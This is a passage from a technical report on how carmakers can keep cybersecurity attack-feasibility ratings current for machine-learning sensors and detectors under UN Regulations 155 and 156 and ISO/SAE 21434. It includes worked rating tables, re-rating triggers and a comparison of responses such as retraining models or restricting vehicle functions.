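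The on-site visit lasts at most five days and covers all the maker's processes, so auditors can check only a sample of individual ratings. The required training for the audit team's cybersecurity expert covers Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 but does not mention machine learning. Surveillance audits follow at least every 12 months. A worked case would help a maker show an auditor how it handles ML attacks, if it includes the paper describing the attack, the date someone read it, the old and new rating points, and the resulting decision.

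### The position in December 2026

Current proposals to amend Regulation 155 mostly concern problems other than keeping attack feasibility ratings current. They cover vehicles that several companies build in stages, separate approval for components, and whether the authority that approves a vehicle must also have issued the maker's CSMS certificate. Five countries, including Germany and the UK, proposed this certificate requirement in May 2026, and industry associations oppose it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's cyber security group discussed it in September without reaching agreement. The outcome could affect which authority receives the yearly monitoring report when two are involved.

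Participants at the same September meeting were invited to consider a "general refresh of Annex 5", which would be an obvious opportunity to add adversarial inputs. None of the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises up to 20 November 2026 adds them or sets a re-rating interval. The group's draft mandate runs until November 2029.

The group is also reviewing the cyber security provisions in the UN rules on automated driving systems. The UK has pointed out that someone could attack a company operating driverless cars, and the cars might then receive unauthorised requests. Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers, but the operator is a customer. The UK wants to close this gap through Annex 5. Its proposal concerns commands and messages, so it would not help against attacks on the car's sensors with an adversarial patch or a laser.

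The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still current but under review. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025), a leader of the joint working group said development would start in 2026 and expected it to take at least three years. A new edition is therefore unlikely before 2029. The scope and structure will stay the same, but the group plans to add more guidance and at least two worked examples, and may change individual requirements.

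Several related documents are further along. ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report on cybersecurity verification and validation, came out on 25 November 2026, according to *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a list of current projects from BSI, the British standards body. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification on assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, was still awaiting approval; DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) had listed a draft in July. ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, which will replace the 2022 guidelines for CSMS audits, was also in the approval phase.

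ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, has been available since December 2024. It is a specification, a step below a full standard, and BSI lists the two parts of its planned successor only as proposals. Because ISO/PAS 8800 concerns safety, makers still need the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, to rate how easily someone could attack an AI component.

Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, including all of Article 15. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For vehicles, Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new rules under the vehicle approval laws.

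The EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally requires makers of products with digital elements to provide security support for at least five years. It also requires them to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. These fixed periods do not apply to type-approved cars, because the Act excludes vehicles that fall under the EU's General Safety Regulation. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage risks for much longer than five years, but leaves them to propose and justify their own response times.

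## From a published attack to a changed rating

Neither the regulation nor the standard explains how to update a feasibility rating in response to a new paper. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) draws on industry projects and discussions with practitioners from at least seven automotive companies. It finds that the standard mentions updates only in a side note. The note lets a company revise its threat scenarios when it evaluates new information, but gives no rule for revising attack paths or feasibility ratings.

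A workable procedure has seven steps. The first five follow clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434, and the last two fill the gap:

| Step | Input | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Papers, reports, warnings, fleet data | Which sources to follow | Unsorted security information |
| 2. Sort | Unsorted information | Could it concern a sensor or model that the company uses? | Short list in order of priority |
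| 3. Evaluate | Short list, list of components | Is it relevant to a particular component? | Cybersecurity event, or an archived item |
| 4. Find the weakness | Event, design documents | Which property of the component does the attack use? | Weakness |
| 5. Analyse | Weakness, attack paths in the TARA | Can an attack path exploit it? | Vulnerability, or reasons why it is not one |
| 6. Re-score | Vulnerability, recorded points | Which of the five factors have changed? | New sum, rating and risk value |
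| 7. Record | Old and new points, evidence | What would make this rating wrong? | Updated record with triggers |

### Where news of attacks comes from

The sources that carmakers use most are poorly suited to ML. *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026), a dissertation by the first author of the gap analysis, cites industry surveys of the sources companies use. In 2023, companies worldwide relied most on their own development documents. In 2024, they relied most on outside sources, especially vulnerability databases and suppliers.

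Vulnerability databases work well for ordinary software but can miss attacks on machine learning models. A scanning tool lists the programs and libraries in a component and compares them with CVE entries, each of which identifies a publicly known vulnerability, normally in a named product and a range of versions. An adversarial patch works against a class of models, such as detectors with similar designs and training data. Researchers often test models that anyone can download, so there may be no vendor to warn, no faulty version to name and no CVE number. A scan of a camera unit might find an outdated image library but miss the detector's vulnerability to an adversarial patch that hides a trailer.

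To hear about such patches, engineers have to follow the places where researchers publish. Preprints often appear months before the conference version. The study of nine LiDAR models, for example, was available in 2023 and reached a conference in February 2024. Preprints also contain more errors, such as the bug in the first report on the broken ensemble defence. Engineers need to monitor code separately because researchers may release it long after the paper. A maker can list the code repositories for attacks it knows about and check them automatically.

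The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. (A collection of simulated attacks on detectors, also called ATLAS, is unrelated.) Analysts can use the catalogue to check whether a TARA omits a whole type of attack, such as poisoning the training data. It is less useful for learning quickly about a new adversarial patch.

Some information never becomes public. Carmakers and suppliers confidentially exchange details of attacks and vulnerabilities through Auto-ISAC, an industry group that began work in 2016, and Japan has had its own group since 2021. Makers can also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in the maker's products. In the surveys Grimm cites, companies that considered themselves very mature used these programmes about three times as often as others.

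Fleet data is the hardest source to use. Suppose each car compares the signs it reads with a digital map and reports any mismatch. If a million cars each read 50 signs a day, and the check wrongly flags one reading in 100,000, the maker receives 500 false alarms a day. Grimm names alert fatigue as a problem for analysts. The dissertation proposes that cars send only critical items immediately and store the rest in case an analyst asks for them. Cars would also report their surroundings and operating state. Location is especially useful for detecting altered signs, because an altered sign should produce alarms from many cars in one place, while random errors are scattered across the map.

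### Sorting 250 papers a month

An engineer would need about 42 hours a month to skim 250 new papers at ten minutes each, which is feasible for a carmaker, but testing them all is not. If a trial on the carmaker's own model takes two weeks, one team can do about 25 a year, which is less than 1% of the papers.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, sorting only removes irrelevant items. Grimm and colleagues want it to set priorities too, for example by the number of vehicles affected and the potential harm. They also point out that information is more urgent if it is already public. For ML attacks, the recorded scores can help set these priorities. Released code can take 13 points off a sum, so a new paper matters more for an attack path with 30 points than for one with 45.

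Searching this literature by sensor and task is more reliable than searching by keyword, because the maker can match the sensor and task against its list of components. A search for "stop sign" misses a paper about trailers, and one for "adversarial patch" may return work on medical scans. Grimm expects AI to take over some of the analysts' work, and a language model could do much of the first sorting of papers. Someone should still check a sample of the rejected papers, because a relevant one would otherwise go unnoticed.

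Grimm and colleagues recommend archiving the rejected items. A paper that needs the model's weights may seem harmless until someone extracts them.

### A relevance test for a new paper

Engineers can narrow down the short list with five questions, starting with those that are cheapest to answer:

| Question | What counts as a yes | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper cover the same sensor and task? | A comparable sensor generation and the same job, such as finding vehicles in camera images | Archive the paper, unless the method could carry over |
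| Could a real attacker get the same access? | An attacker considered in the TARA could obtain the weights, queries or position that the researchers had | Keep the points for the missing access |
| Did the researchers test it physically? | A real sensor recorded a real object at driving distances | Keep the time needed to make it work physically |
| Has anyone reproduced it? | Another group, or the maker using the released code, got similar results | Treat any new rating as provisional |
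| Does it work on the maker's own model? | The attack succeeds against the current production model, ideally in a complete vehicle | Record who tried, for how long and with what access |

Breier and Hou apply a similar test to attacks on chips. They treat an attack as known if someone has published it for the same component family in a comparable configuration. A known attack makes an attack path credible only if an attacker considered in the TARA could get the access the researchers had.

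Deciding what counts as the same family is harder for an ML model, which has no equivalent of a chip's part number. The FRAME method of Shapira and colleagues partly answers this by matching published attacks to a system by task, type of data and model architecture, among other things. Matching on these three would not have been enough for LiDAR spoofing, where the attack's success depended on the timing of the sensor's pulses. Analysts should therefore compare the sensors first when an attack targets the sensor.

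Answering the last question often depends on a supplier. According to Song, Woo and colleagues (2026) in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, the carmaker knows how the vehicle's systems interact, and the supplier knows the hardware and software inside each one. The carmaker typically bases its first TARA on a preliminary architecture and assumptions, and suppliers may use different rating methods. Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results and report that companies typically share as little as possible.

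The contract that divides security work between carmaker and supplier should therefore entitle the carmaker to receive the points for each factor as well as the rating. It should also require the supplier to give notice whenever it retrains the model, and set a deadline for testing a new attack on it. Breier and Hou suggest asking chip suppliers whether they claim resistance for the exact function and configuration in use, and what evaluation results they can share. Both questions are equally useful to ask about a detector.

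Song and colleagues propose a procedure for combining the two sides' results. They tried it on one control unit of a virtual vehicle, using a commercial TARA tool, and asked experts for their opinion. The procedure covers the concept and development phases, so a maker would have to extend it to cover the years after the sale.

### From cybersecurity event to vulnerability

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a paper counts as a cybersecurity event once engineers find it relevant to a particular component. In IT security, an event usually means something that happens in a system. Grimm and colleagues would adopt the IT meaning and call relevant information an "indicator". The distinction matters because a preprint describes something that could happen, so the maker usually has time to analyse it, while an altered sign on a public road may need a response the same day. A maker that puts both in one queue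 may react too slowly to the sign.

Next, engineers should name the weakness by describing the property that the attack uses, not just the paper. "The detector misses vehicles when a printed pattern covers part of the rear" is a useful entry because it will also fit the next paper on such patterns.

Grimm and colleagues then distinguish two cases. If the TARA already contains an attack path that uses the weakness, the analyst updates its feasibility and risk value. If it doesn't, the analyst has to add the overlooked threat before scoring anything. The release of code for a known patch attack belongs to the first case. The attack in which a lead vehicle steers the victim's car to a chosen destination probably belongs to the second.

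Deciding whether a weakness is a vulnerability is less informative for ML than for ordinary software. Almost every learned detector can be fooled somehow, so a weakness will usually count as a vulnerability, and the feasibility rating has to show how serious it is. If the maker decides that a weakness is not a vulnerability, the standard requires reasons. For example, the maker might argue that the car brakes for anything its radar detects, even if the camera misses it. That argument depends on the current software, so the maker should record it as an assumption.

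A supplier may describe the weakness at the level of a single network layer, while the carmaker needs to know whether the car will brake. Grimm and colleagues expect engineers to connect the two by working up from the details to the whole vehicle, the reverse of the order they follow in development.

### Triggers that reopen a rating

A manufacturer can decide in advance what will trigger a review of a rating, so that the review does not depend on someone happening to think of it.

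| Kind | Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Published attack on a comparable component | All attack paths through that component |
| Event | Release of code or a tool for a known attack | Elapsed time and expertise |
| Event | Leak or extraction of a model's weights | Knowledge of the item |
| Event | Retrained or replaced model | Every rating that relies on tests of the old model |
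| Event | New sensor | Attack paths through the sensor, including easier alternatives |
| Event | New function that uses the model's output | Impact as well as feasibility |
| Date | Yearly monitoring report | Ratings close to the next level |
| Date | Renewal of the CSMS certificate, at least every three years | All ratings for ML components |
| Date | End of a supplier's support | Ratings that rely on the supplier's information |
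| Measured value | Attack success in a regular test passes a set limit | The attack path that the test covers |
| Measured value | A current AI agent adapts a published attack faster than the rating assumes | Elapsed time and expertise |

Breier and Hou name three events that should reopen a decision about a chip attack. The first is a change in the vehicle's architecture or in the attacker types the TARA covers. The second is a new entry in the maker's inventory of secret keys or of security decisions, such as whether to accept a software update. The third is a published attack on a component family used in the vehicle.

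The first and last events apply to ML components unchanged. A maker could list its models and the functions that act on their output, in place of the inventory of keys and decisions. If engineers let the automatic brake use a detector that previously only triggered a warning, the maker would add that use to the list and have to review the rating.

All three of Breier and Hou's triggers are events, so they work only if someone notices the event. As a backup, a scheduled yearly review would eventually catch a paper that everyone missed, though the rating might be wrong for months before then.

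Measured values need a limit that allows for random variation. If a patch normally succeeds in 10% of simulated drives, the standard error for 100 drives is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A limit of 12% would therefore often raise a false alarm, while a limit of 20% would almost never do so. The test also needs new attacks from time to time, because reusing the same patches shows whether the model has become weaker but not whether attackers have improved.

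### A rating record that can go out of date

A useful record contains the attack path, the sensor and model versions, and the points for each factor with reasons. It also contains the date, evidence, assumptions and triggers, and shows how many points the sum can lose before the rating changes.

The invented example of the printed patch that hides a parked trailer from a front camera might have this history. The impact is severe throughout. The points are for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment, in that order:

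| Date | Points | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value | Points to spare | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 17, 6, 7, 4, 0 | 34 | Very low | 2 | 9 | The attacker needs the weights, which the supplier keeps confidential |
| February 2026 | 17, 6, 0, 4, 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 | 2 | Nobody has released code for the transfer method |
| September 2026 | 4, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 11 | High | 5 | None needed | Provisional: a missed trailer leads to a collision |
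| November 2026 | 17, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 24 | Low | 3 | 4 | Turning a missed trailer into a collision takes more than a month |

In February 2026, researchers publish the transfer method. The paper covers the same sensor and task, the attack needs no secret information, and the team uses printed patches on a real vehicle. The rating stays very low, but the engineer records that only 2 points remain and adds the release of code as a trigger.

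That trigger fires in September. The maker runs the released code against its own detector, which misses the trailer. Nobody has tested yet whether the car would hit the trailer, so the engineer assumes it would and rates the feasibility as high.

The maker then gives a team of experts a month on a test track and full access to the software. They fail to cause a collision because the tracking software still recognises the trailer from earlier images. The trial is evidence that even experts need more than a month, so elapsed time goes back to 17 points. It doesn't rule out that a merely proficient attacker could succeed within six months, so expertise stays at 3. The new sum is 24.

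The value of such a trial depends on the testers' skill. If the maker had used proficient engineers instead of experts, their failure would have been weak evidence of what an expert could do in a month. That combination scores 14 points, which gives a medium rating and a risk value of 4.

The November entry also needs its own triggers. A new version of the tracking software or a paper on fooling trackers would reopen it. If someone publishes the missing step with code, the sum falls back to 11.

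If the maker accepted the risk in February, its cybersecurity claim should also include the assumption about unreleased code. For their model gateway, for example, Breier and Hou excluded attacks through compromised software because no software could control the chip's voltage or clock, and they recorded this as a claim to revisit if the microcontroller changes.

### Evidence for lowering a rating

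Breier and Hou distinguish two kinds of evidence that a chip resists an attack. Documented evidence is a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party, covering the exact function and configuration in use. Demonstrated evidence, the stronger kind, consists of test results from production-representative hardware and software that the maker's own team can review. They require demonstrated evidence when the impact is at least major and a successful attack would either affect more than one vehicle or defeat a central protection. They also require it for many published attacks.

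A description of a countermeasure counts as neither. Breier and Hou cite a cipher with an error check that was meant to detect faults but was ineffective, because it tested single bits and a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once.

Until the required evidence is available, analysts assume that the component has no special resistance. In the model gateway, for example, a supplier's evaluation summary for the security chip supports a sum of 27, which gives a very low feasibility rating and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the same attack path scores 8 points and has a risk value of 5. If someone published an attack on that chip family, the summary would no longer be enough to support the very low rating.

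Many published defences of ML models have failed under adaptive attacks, so documented evidence for a defence is a weak basis on its own for a lower rating. A reasonable minimum is to test it with adaptive attacks on the production model and sensor. The lower rating should apply only to vehicles with the tested version, and it should lapse when the supplier retrains the model or someone publishes a relevant new attack.

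The number of test runs also matters. If a patch fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139). At that rate, a roadside attacker might only have to wait for a few more cars to pass. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, which is realistic in a simulator but expensive on a test track.

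If a credible paper is enough to raise a rating but only a demanding test can lower it, ratings will tend to rise. A TARA in which most attacks are rated high does not help anyone set priorities, and engineers may start to ignore it as they ignore frequent alarms. Breier and Hou cannot say whether their rules cause this problem for chips, because all ten published attacks they checked had succeeded. One safeguard is to give every provisional increase a deadline for the trial that will confirm or reverse it, as in the September entry for the trailer patch.

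### Proposals for continuous updating

Several researchers have proposed ways to keep a TARA up to date, but none of these four tested the proposal on attacks against a camera or LiDAR detector:

| Proposal | What it updates | What the researchers tried it on | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP framework, 2023 | Feasibility ratings, from social media posts | Reprogramming of engine controllers; tampering with excavator filters | Measures popularity; depends on the period chosen; open to manipulation |
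| ACTISM, 2024 | CVSS scores and impact, from new disclosures | One Tesla infotainment disclosure; survey of 16 practitioners | Mixes impact into feasibility; manual; needs constant threat information |
| Chalmers gap analysis, 2023 | The process for managing TARA results | Comparison with IT security guidelines and industry experience | No trial; no scoring rules |
| KIT dissertation, 2026 | The same process, linked to monitoring of the fleet | Monitoring and response on a miniature truck | No company has tried the process; no scoring rules |

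*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem with the attack-vector approach, which rates every physical attack very low even though many owners have their own engine controllers reprogrammed, with unlimited time and access. The framework searches Twitter for hashtags such as #dpfdelete and #chiptuning, weighs the posts by views and interactions, and adjusts the ratings to match. Physical reprogramming ranked highest when the framework used posts from all years, but a local attack through the diagnostic port ranked above it when the framework used only recent posts.

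This sensitivity to the chosen period can be useful because it may reflect a real change in what attackers do, but two analysts who choose different periods can get different ratings for the same threat on the same day. Oberti and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could plant misleading posts, and plan to filter out such posts.

A second part of the framework estimates how much money attackers could afford to invest. For excavators in Europe, Oberti and colleagues estimate 1,406 potential buyers of a device that disables the exhaust filter, at €360 each, which gives a market of €506,160 a year. Each device leaves €310 after unit costs, so three competing sellers would each make 1,406 × 310 / 3, or about €145,000. Oberti and colleagues conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an attacker who invests that much.

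The framework would be of little use for patch and laser attacks, because it adjusts ratings only for attacks that the owner approves of, and owners have no reason to buy a device that makes their own car fail to detect a pedestrian. Popularity is also a poor measure of effort, since an easy attack may attract little interest online.

ACTISM comes closer to re-rating a threat after a publication. After researchers disclosed a way to unlock Tesla's infotainment system, Huang and colleagues updated their rating of the threat that someone reverse-engineers an infotainment system's firmware. The CVSS score rose from 3.9 to 6.4, and they changed the feasibility from low to medium.

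Much of that increase is unrelated to feasibility, because Huang and colleagues use the overall CVSS score, which includes the damage an attack does. Changing only the three values that reflect the disclosure itself (the maturity of the attack code, the available fixes and the confidence in the report) gives a score of 4.2. The rest of the increase comes from higher values for damage. Huang and colleagues also raise the separate impact rating from low to high, so the same damage counts twice in the risk.

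The disclosure changed none of the four values that the CVSS-based approach in Annex G uses, so the score stayed at 0.38 and the rating stayed at "very low". ACTISM does respond to new information, but it mixes impact into feasibility.

The 16 practitioners surveyed, from a range of industries in Singapore, rated ACTISM's relevance 4.5 out of 5 on average. Some pointed out that it needs a constant supply of threat information and that none of the workflow is automated. Ratings can become inconsistent, as they do in the paper itself, where one threat to the car's central gateway has medium feasibility in the scoring table but high feasibility in the risk table. This difference raises the threat's risk from high to extreme.

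The gap analysis and the dissertation focus on who updates what, without changing the scoring method. Both propose a permanent process for controlling access to TARA results, deciding what suppliers receive and passing new findings to the people responsible for each rating. After each case, analysts would also review whether their original assumptions about difficulty were right. For ML ratings, this review could show whether a team regularly overestimates the time an attack takes.

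Grimm adds a database that links each vehicle to its components, known risks and past incidents. If it also contained the version of every ML model, an engineer could find out within minutes which cars a new attack affects. In the dissertation, Grimm demonstrated the database and the monitoring on a miniature truck with an adaptive headlight. Grimm has submitted the process to the committee responsible for ISO/SAE 21434, and an industry partner agreed that the standard lacks a review after each case. To use the database, a company first needs a machine-readable TARA, which Grimm notes is not guaranteed today.

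## Responding to a raised rating in vehicles already on the road

When a rating rises, a maker may have to reduce a risk it had previously accepted in cars that customers already own. In the invented trailer example, this happened when the risk value rose from 2 to 3. The maker can retrain the model, add a check, restrict the function, switch it off or recall the cars.

### How long each response takes

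Grimm warns that a software update may take months to develop. The dissertation therefore proposes interim responses that an authority approves in advance, so the maker only has to activate them over the air. Grimm's example is cutting the car's internet connection. That wouldn't stop an attack that uses a printed patch, but for such attacks a maker could prepare a mode that caps the speed of automated driving or no longer relies on the camera alone.

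Apart from the months that Grimm gives for an update, the times in this table are rough estimates:

| Response | Time until it takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the function off | Days with advance approval, otherwise months | Drivers lose a function that prevents accidents |
| Restrict where, when or how fast it runs | Days with advance approval, otherwise months | The attack still works wherever the function runs |
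| Add a plausibility check or a second sensor's vote | Months | More false alarms |
| Retrain the model | Months, and again after the next attack | Lower accuracy in normal driving |
| Recall the cars to fit new hardware | A year or more | High cost, and some owners never come |

A recall for new hardware is slow because the maker has to design and produce the part before owners can bring in their cars. US rules require the maker to notify owners within 60 days of reporting a defect, but the part may not exist by then. If the remedy is only software, the maker can carry out the recall over the air.

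### How far each response lowers the risk

Suppose someone publishes the missing step from an undetected trailer to a collision, with code. The points below are again for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment, and the impact is severe:

| Response | Points | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Restrict the function to roads where an attacker would find it difficult to place a trailer | 4, 3, 0, 10, 0 | 17 | Medium | 4 |
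| Retrain, but an expert finds a new patch within a month | 4, 6, 0, 4, 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Retrain, and a new patch takes an expert up to six months | 17, 6, 0, 4, 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Also brake when the radar reports an obstacle, with no known attack on both sensors | 19, 6, 0, 4, 0 | 29 | Very low | 2 |

The restriction alone is not enough, because the risk value is still 3 even if a speed cap also reduces the impact from severe to major. The radar lowers the calculated risk much more, but only if it reports a parked trailer. The maker would have to test this case, because many car radars filter out stationary objects to keep the car from braking for bridges and signs.

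How the car combines the two sensors also matters. Suppose the patch always fools the camera and the radar independently misses 10% of trailers. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses 10% of trailers, while a car that brakes only when both do misses all of them. Requiring both sensors works better against ghost objects, because a car that brakes on either sensor's detection will brake for a ghost that appears in only one. A maker that adds radar to counter attacks that hide objects should therefore also re-score attacks that inject ghost objects.

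Switching the function off removes the attack path, but it can do more harm than the attack. If automatic braking prevents 200 collisions a year across a fleet, attackers would have to cause more than 200 equally serious ones a year before switching it off made the fleet safer. EU law also requires emergency braking and speed assistance in new cars, so a maker that disabled either could breach the conditions of its type approval.

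### Why retraining differs from fixing a bug

A programmer can close a hole in ordinary software for every input by adding the missing check, but a detector has no faulty line to correct. Retraining it adjusts many weights at once, which can change how it responds to scenes unrelated to the attack. The attacker can then search the retrained model for another pattern that fools it.

Researchers disagree about how well retraining protects against new attacks. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdROD* that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks used in training. In *PBCAT* (2025), a retrained detector also resisted two patch attacks that were not used in its training. The attackers had computed those patches on an undefended detector, and the retrained detectors resisted such transfer attacks better than white-box attacks. Retraining of this kind would stop many attackers who print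 an existing patch, but it gives less protection once someone extracts the new weights.

A fresh attack on the retrained model is therefore an essential test. *IPG* (2025), another method for patch training, includes one and compares normal accuracy before and after retraining. Zheng and colleagues found that how well the detector finds the attacked object is a better measure of a defence's performance than how accurately the defence finds the patch.

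### What robustness costs in normal driving

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists lower accuracy on unaltered images as a drawback of adversarial training. The size of the loss depends on the method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compared ordinary adversarial training with a new method, ARAFT, on two models that recognise a location from a picture. The scores are percentages of pictures for which the model's first choice was correct:

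| Result | SuperVLAD model | BoQ model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy lost after three rounds of ordinary adversarial training | 9.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Normal accuracy lost after three rounds of ARAFT | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Best score under attack if the loss may not exceed 5 points, ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Best score under attack if the loss may not exceed 5 points, ARAFT | 47.3 | 55.3 |
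| Best score under attack if the loss may not exceed 10 points, ordinary training | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| Best score under attack at any loss, ordinary training | 56.1 | 58.3 |

Ordinary training eventually made the models more robust than ARAFT did, but only after normal accuracy had fallen by 13 to 14 points. These models recognise places, so the exact figures may not carry over to an obstacle detector.

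Robust image classifiers also lose accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the robust models in *VanillaBench* classified 50% to 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.58% for the reference model. The robust models were also substantially less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture.

If a detector is right 95% of the time, losing 5 percentage points of accuracy doubles its errors, and these can occur on any journey, whether or not there is an attacker. The maker therefore has to repeat the ordinary safety tests, including those for night, rain and pedestrians, as well as the tests with patches.

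### Getting a new model into the car

UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle makers to have a certified software update management system. According to VCA, it has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers use software to change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to all new types. ISO 24089 is the closest matching standard.

The paragraph numbers below come from Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original 2021 text:

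| Step | Paragraph | What it means for a retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Find the systems that depend on the updated one | 7.1.1.5 | List everything that uses the detections, such as tracking and braking |
| Identify the target cars and check compatibility | 7.1.1.6, 7.1.1.7 | Match the model to each car's camera and processor |
| Assess effects on approved systems, test results and safe operation | 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.10 | Earlier braking tests used the old model, so they may no longer cover the car |
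| Record the purpose and effects, and confirm successful validation | 7.1.2.5 | Include the attack, and accuracy before and after |
| Protect the update from tampering | 7.1.3, 7.2.1.1 | An attacker who can replace the model does not need a patch |
| Inform the user and install the update safely | 7.2.2.1 to 7.2.2.4 | The car needs enough power, and a way back to the old version or into a safe state |

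If an installation fails and a car returns to the old version, it runs the vulnerable model again, so the higher rating still applies to it. Small changes can also fall under these rules, because the definition of a software update includes a change of configuration parameters (2.3). For example, changing the confidence threshold at which a detector reports an object could count as an update.

If the new model affects an approved system such as automatic braking, the maker may need an extension of that system's type approval. Under Regulation 156's own clause for changes to a vehicle type, for example, the authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a new test report, and it then confirms, extends or refuses the approval (8.1). After an extension, the maker must change the RXSWIN, a number that identifies the software relevant to a particular UN regulation (7.2.1.2.1).

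The regulation sets no deadline for the authority's decision. It also does not specify the validation tests, so a model could go through every step without anyone having tried an adaptive attack on it.

The rules for cars already on the road are still changing. In November 2025, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the 01 series of amendments to the regulation. According to a document on its interpretation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, updating registered vehicles requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during the update. The only exception is systems the maker does not plan to update.

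GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let makers apply for separate approvals for the software in registered and new vehicles, for example after the hardware in production has changed. The plan would also clarify that makers can seek extensions for registered vehicles after production has ended. This would help owners of older cars, which are often out of production when a new attack appears.

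### What an update cannot change

A software update can't add pulse-fingerprinting hardware to an old LiDAR, or a radar to a car that has none. Even when software alone would help, the car's computer may be too slow to run it.

Wu and colleagues' defence, for example, generates several different detectors and combines their results, so a patch that fools one may not fool the others. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer, one detector processed 66.9 images per second, but ten running continuously processed only 5.4. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 2.6 metres between images instead of 21 centimetres.

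Wu and colleagues also built a version that saves computing power by normally running one detector and starting the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In a driving simulator, this version was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a stop sign with adversarial patches. A patch that hides the sign from the start might not trigger the extra detectors, because the car would never have tracked the sign.

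If a new model requires someone to recalibrate the camera, Regulation 156 allows the update to proceed only when a skilled person is present or in control of the process (7.1.4.2). Older cars can also lose their mobile connection. US operators switched off their 3G networks in 2022, so cars that depended on them can now receive updates only in other ways, such as in a workshop.

### Reopening the safety case

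A safety case is the documented argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of draft UN rules for fully automated driving, describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The UN adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They don't cover cars with ordinary driver assistance, but ISO 26262 also calls for a safety case.

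A feasibility rating usually enters the safety case as an assumption, for example that nobody is likely to hide a trailer from the camera on purpose. When the rating rises, engineers have to find every claim that depends on this assumption. In the trailer example, these might include:

| Claim | Why the higher rating reopens it |
|---|---|
| The car brakes for stationary vehicles | The tests used trailers without patches |
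| Camera and radar rarely fail together | The figures cover accidental faults, but an attacker can choose a spot where the radar is also weak |
| The simulator represents the road accurately | Nobody has checked how it displays a printed patch |
| The car can handle everything within its permitted operating conditions | Someone can place a patched trailer within those conditions |
| Monitoring will reveal dangerous failures | A missed trailer may leave no entry in the log |

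The response then requires the maker to review other claims. Retraining affects every claim that relies on tests of the old model. A restriction changes the operating conditions that the UN rules require makers to describe, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. If the maker switches off automatic braking, it also has to consider drivers who still expect the car to brake.

A high rating means that the attack takes little effort. It doesn't measure how often anyone will try the attack, so engineers should not convert the new rating directly into an accident probability. The rating does justify treating the patched trailer as a foreseeable situation and testing for it.

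Sidley describes the draft UN rules as requiring makers to monitor their automated vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use the lessons to refine their list of hazards. A laboratory attack is not an occurrence in the fleet, so the rules don't guarantee that a new attack paper will be reflected in the safety case. The maker should therefore link each rating record to the safety case claims that depend on it.

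### When support ends

If nobody maintains a rating, it stays the same while attacks improve. If support for the trailer detector had ended in March 2026, its record would still show a very low rating, because nobody would have noticed the code released in September.

Regulation 155 requires risk management until the last car of a type reaches the end of its life, but neither it nor ISO/SAE 21434 specifies how many years a maker must supply fixes. The promised support period therefore depends on the maker and the model. US law requires makers to repair safety defects for free for 15 years after the first sale, but a maker may dispute whether a vulnerability to deliberate attacks is a safety defect.

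Ten years of support would not cover the average vehicle on US roads, which was 12.8 years old in 2025. At the US scrappage rate of 4.5% a year, about 79% of cars would remain after five years, 63% after ten and 50% after fifteen. The true shares at five and ten years are probably higher, because owners scrap few young cars.

How long buyers get support also depends on when the support period starts. If a maker builds a model for seven years and supports it for ten years from the first sale, the last buyers get only three years.

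The legal penalties also become weaker as vehicles age. A manufacturer that lets its cybersecurity certificate lapse can lose the type approval, but this matters little once production has ended. A lapsed certificate for the update management system does not invalidate existing approvals (Regulation 156, paragraph 6.10).

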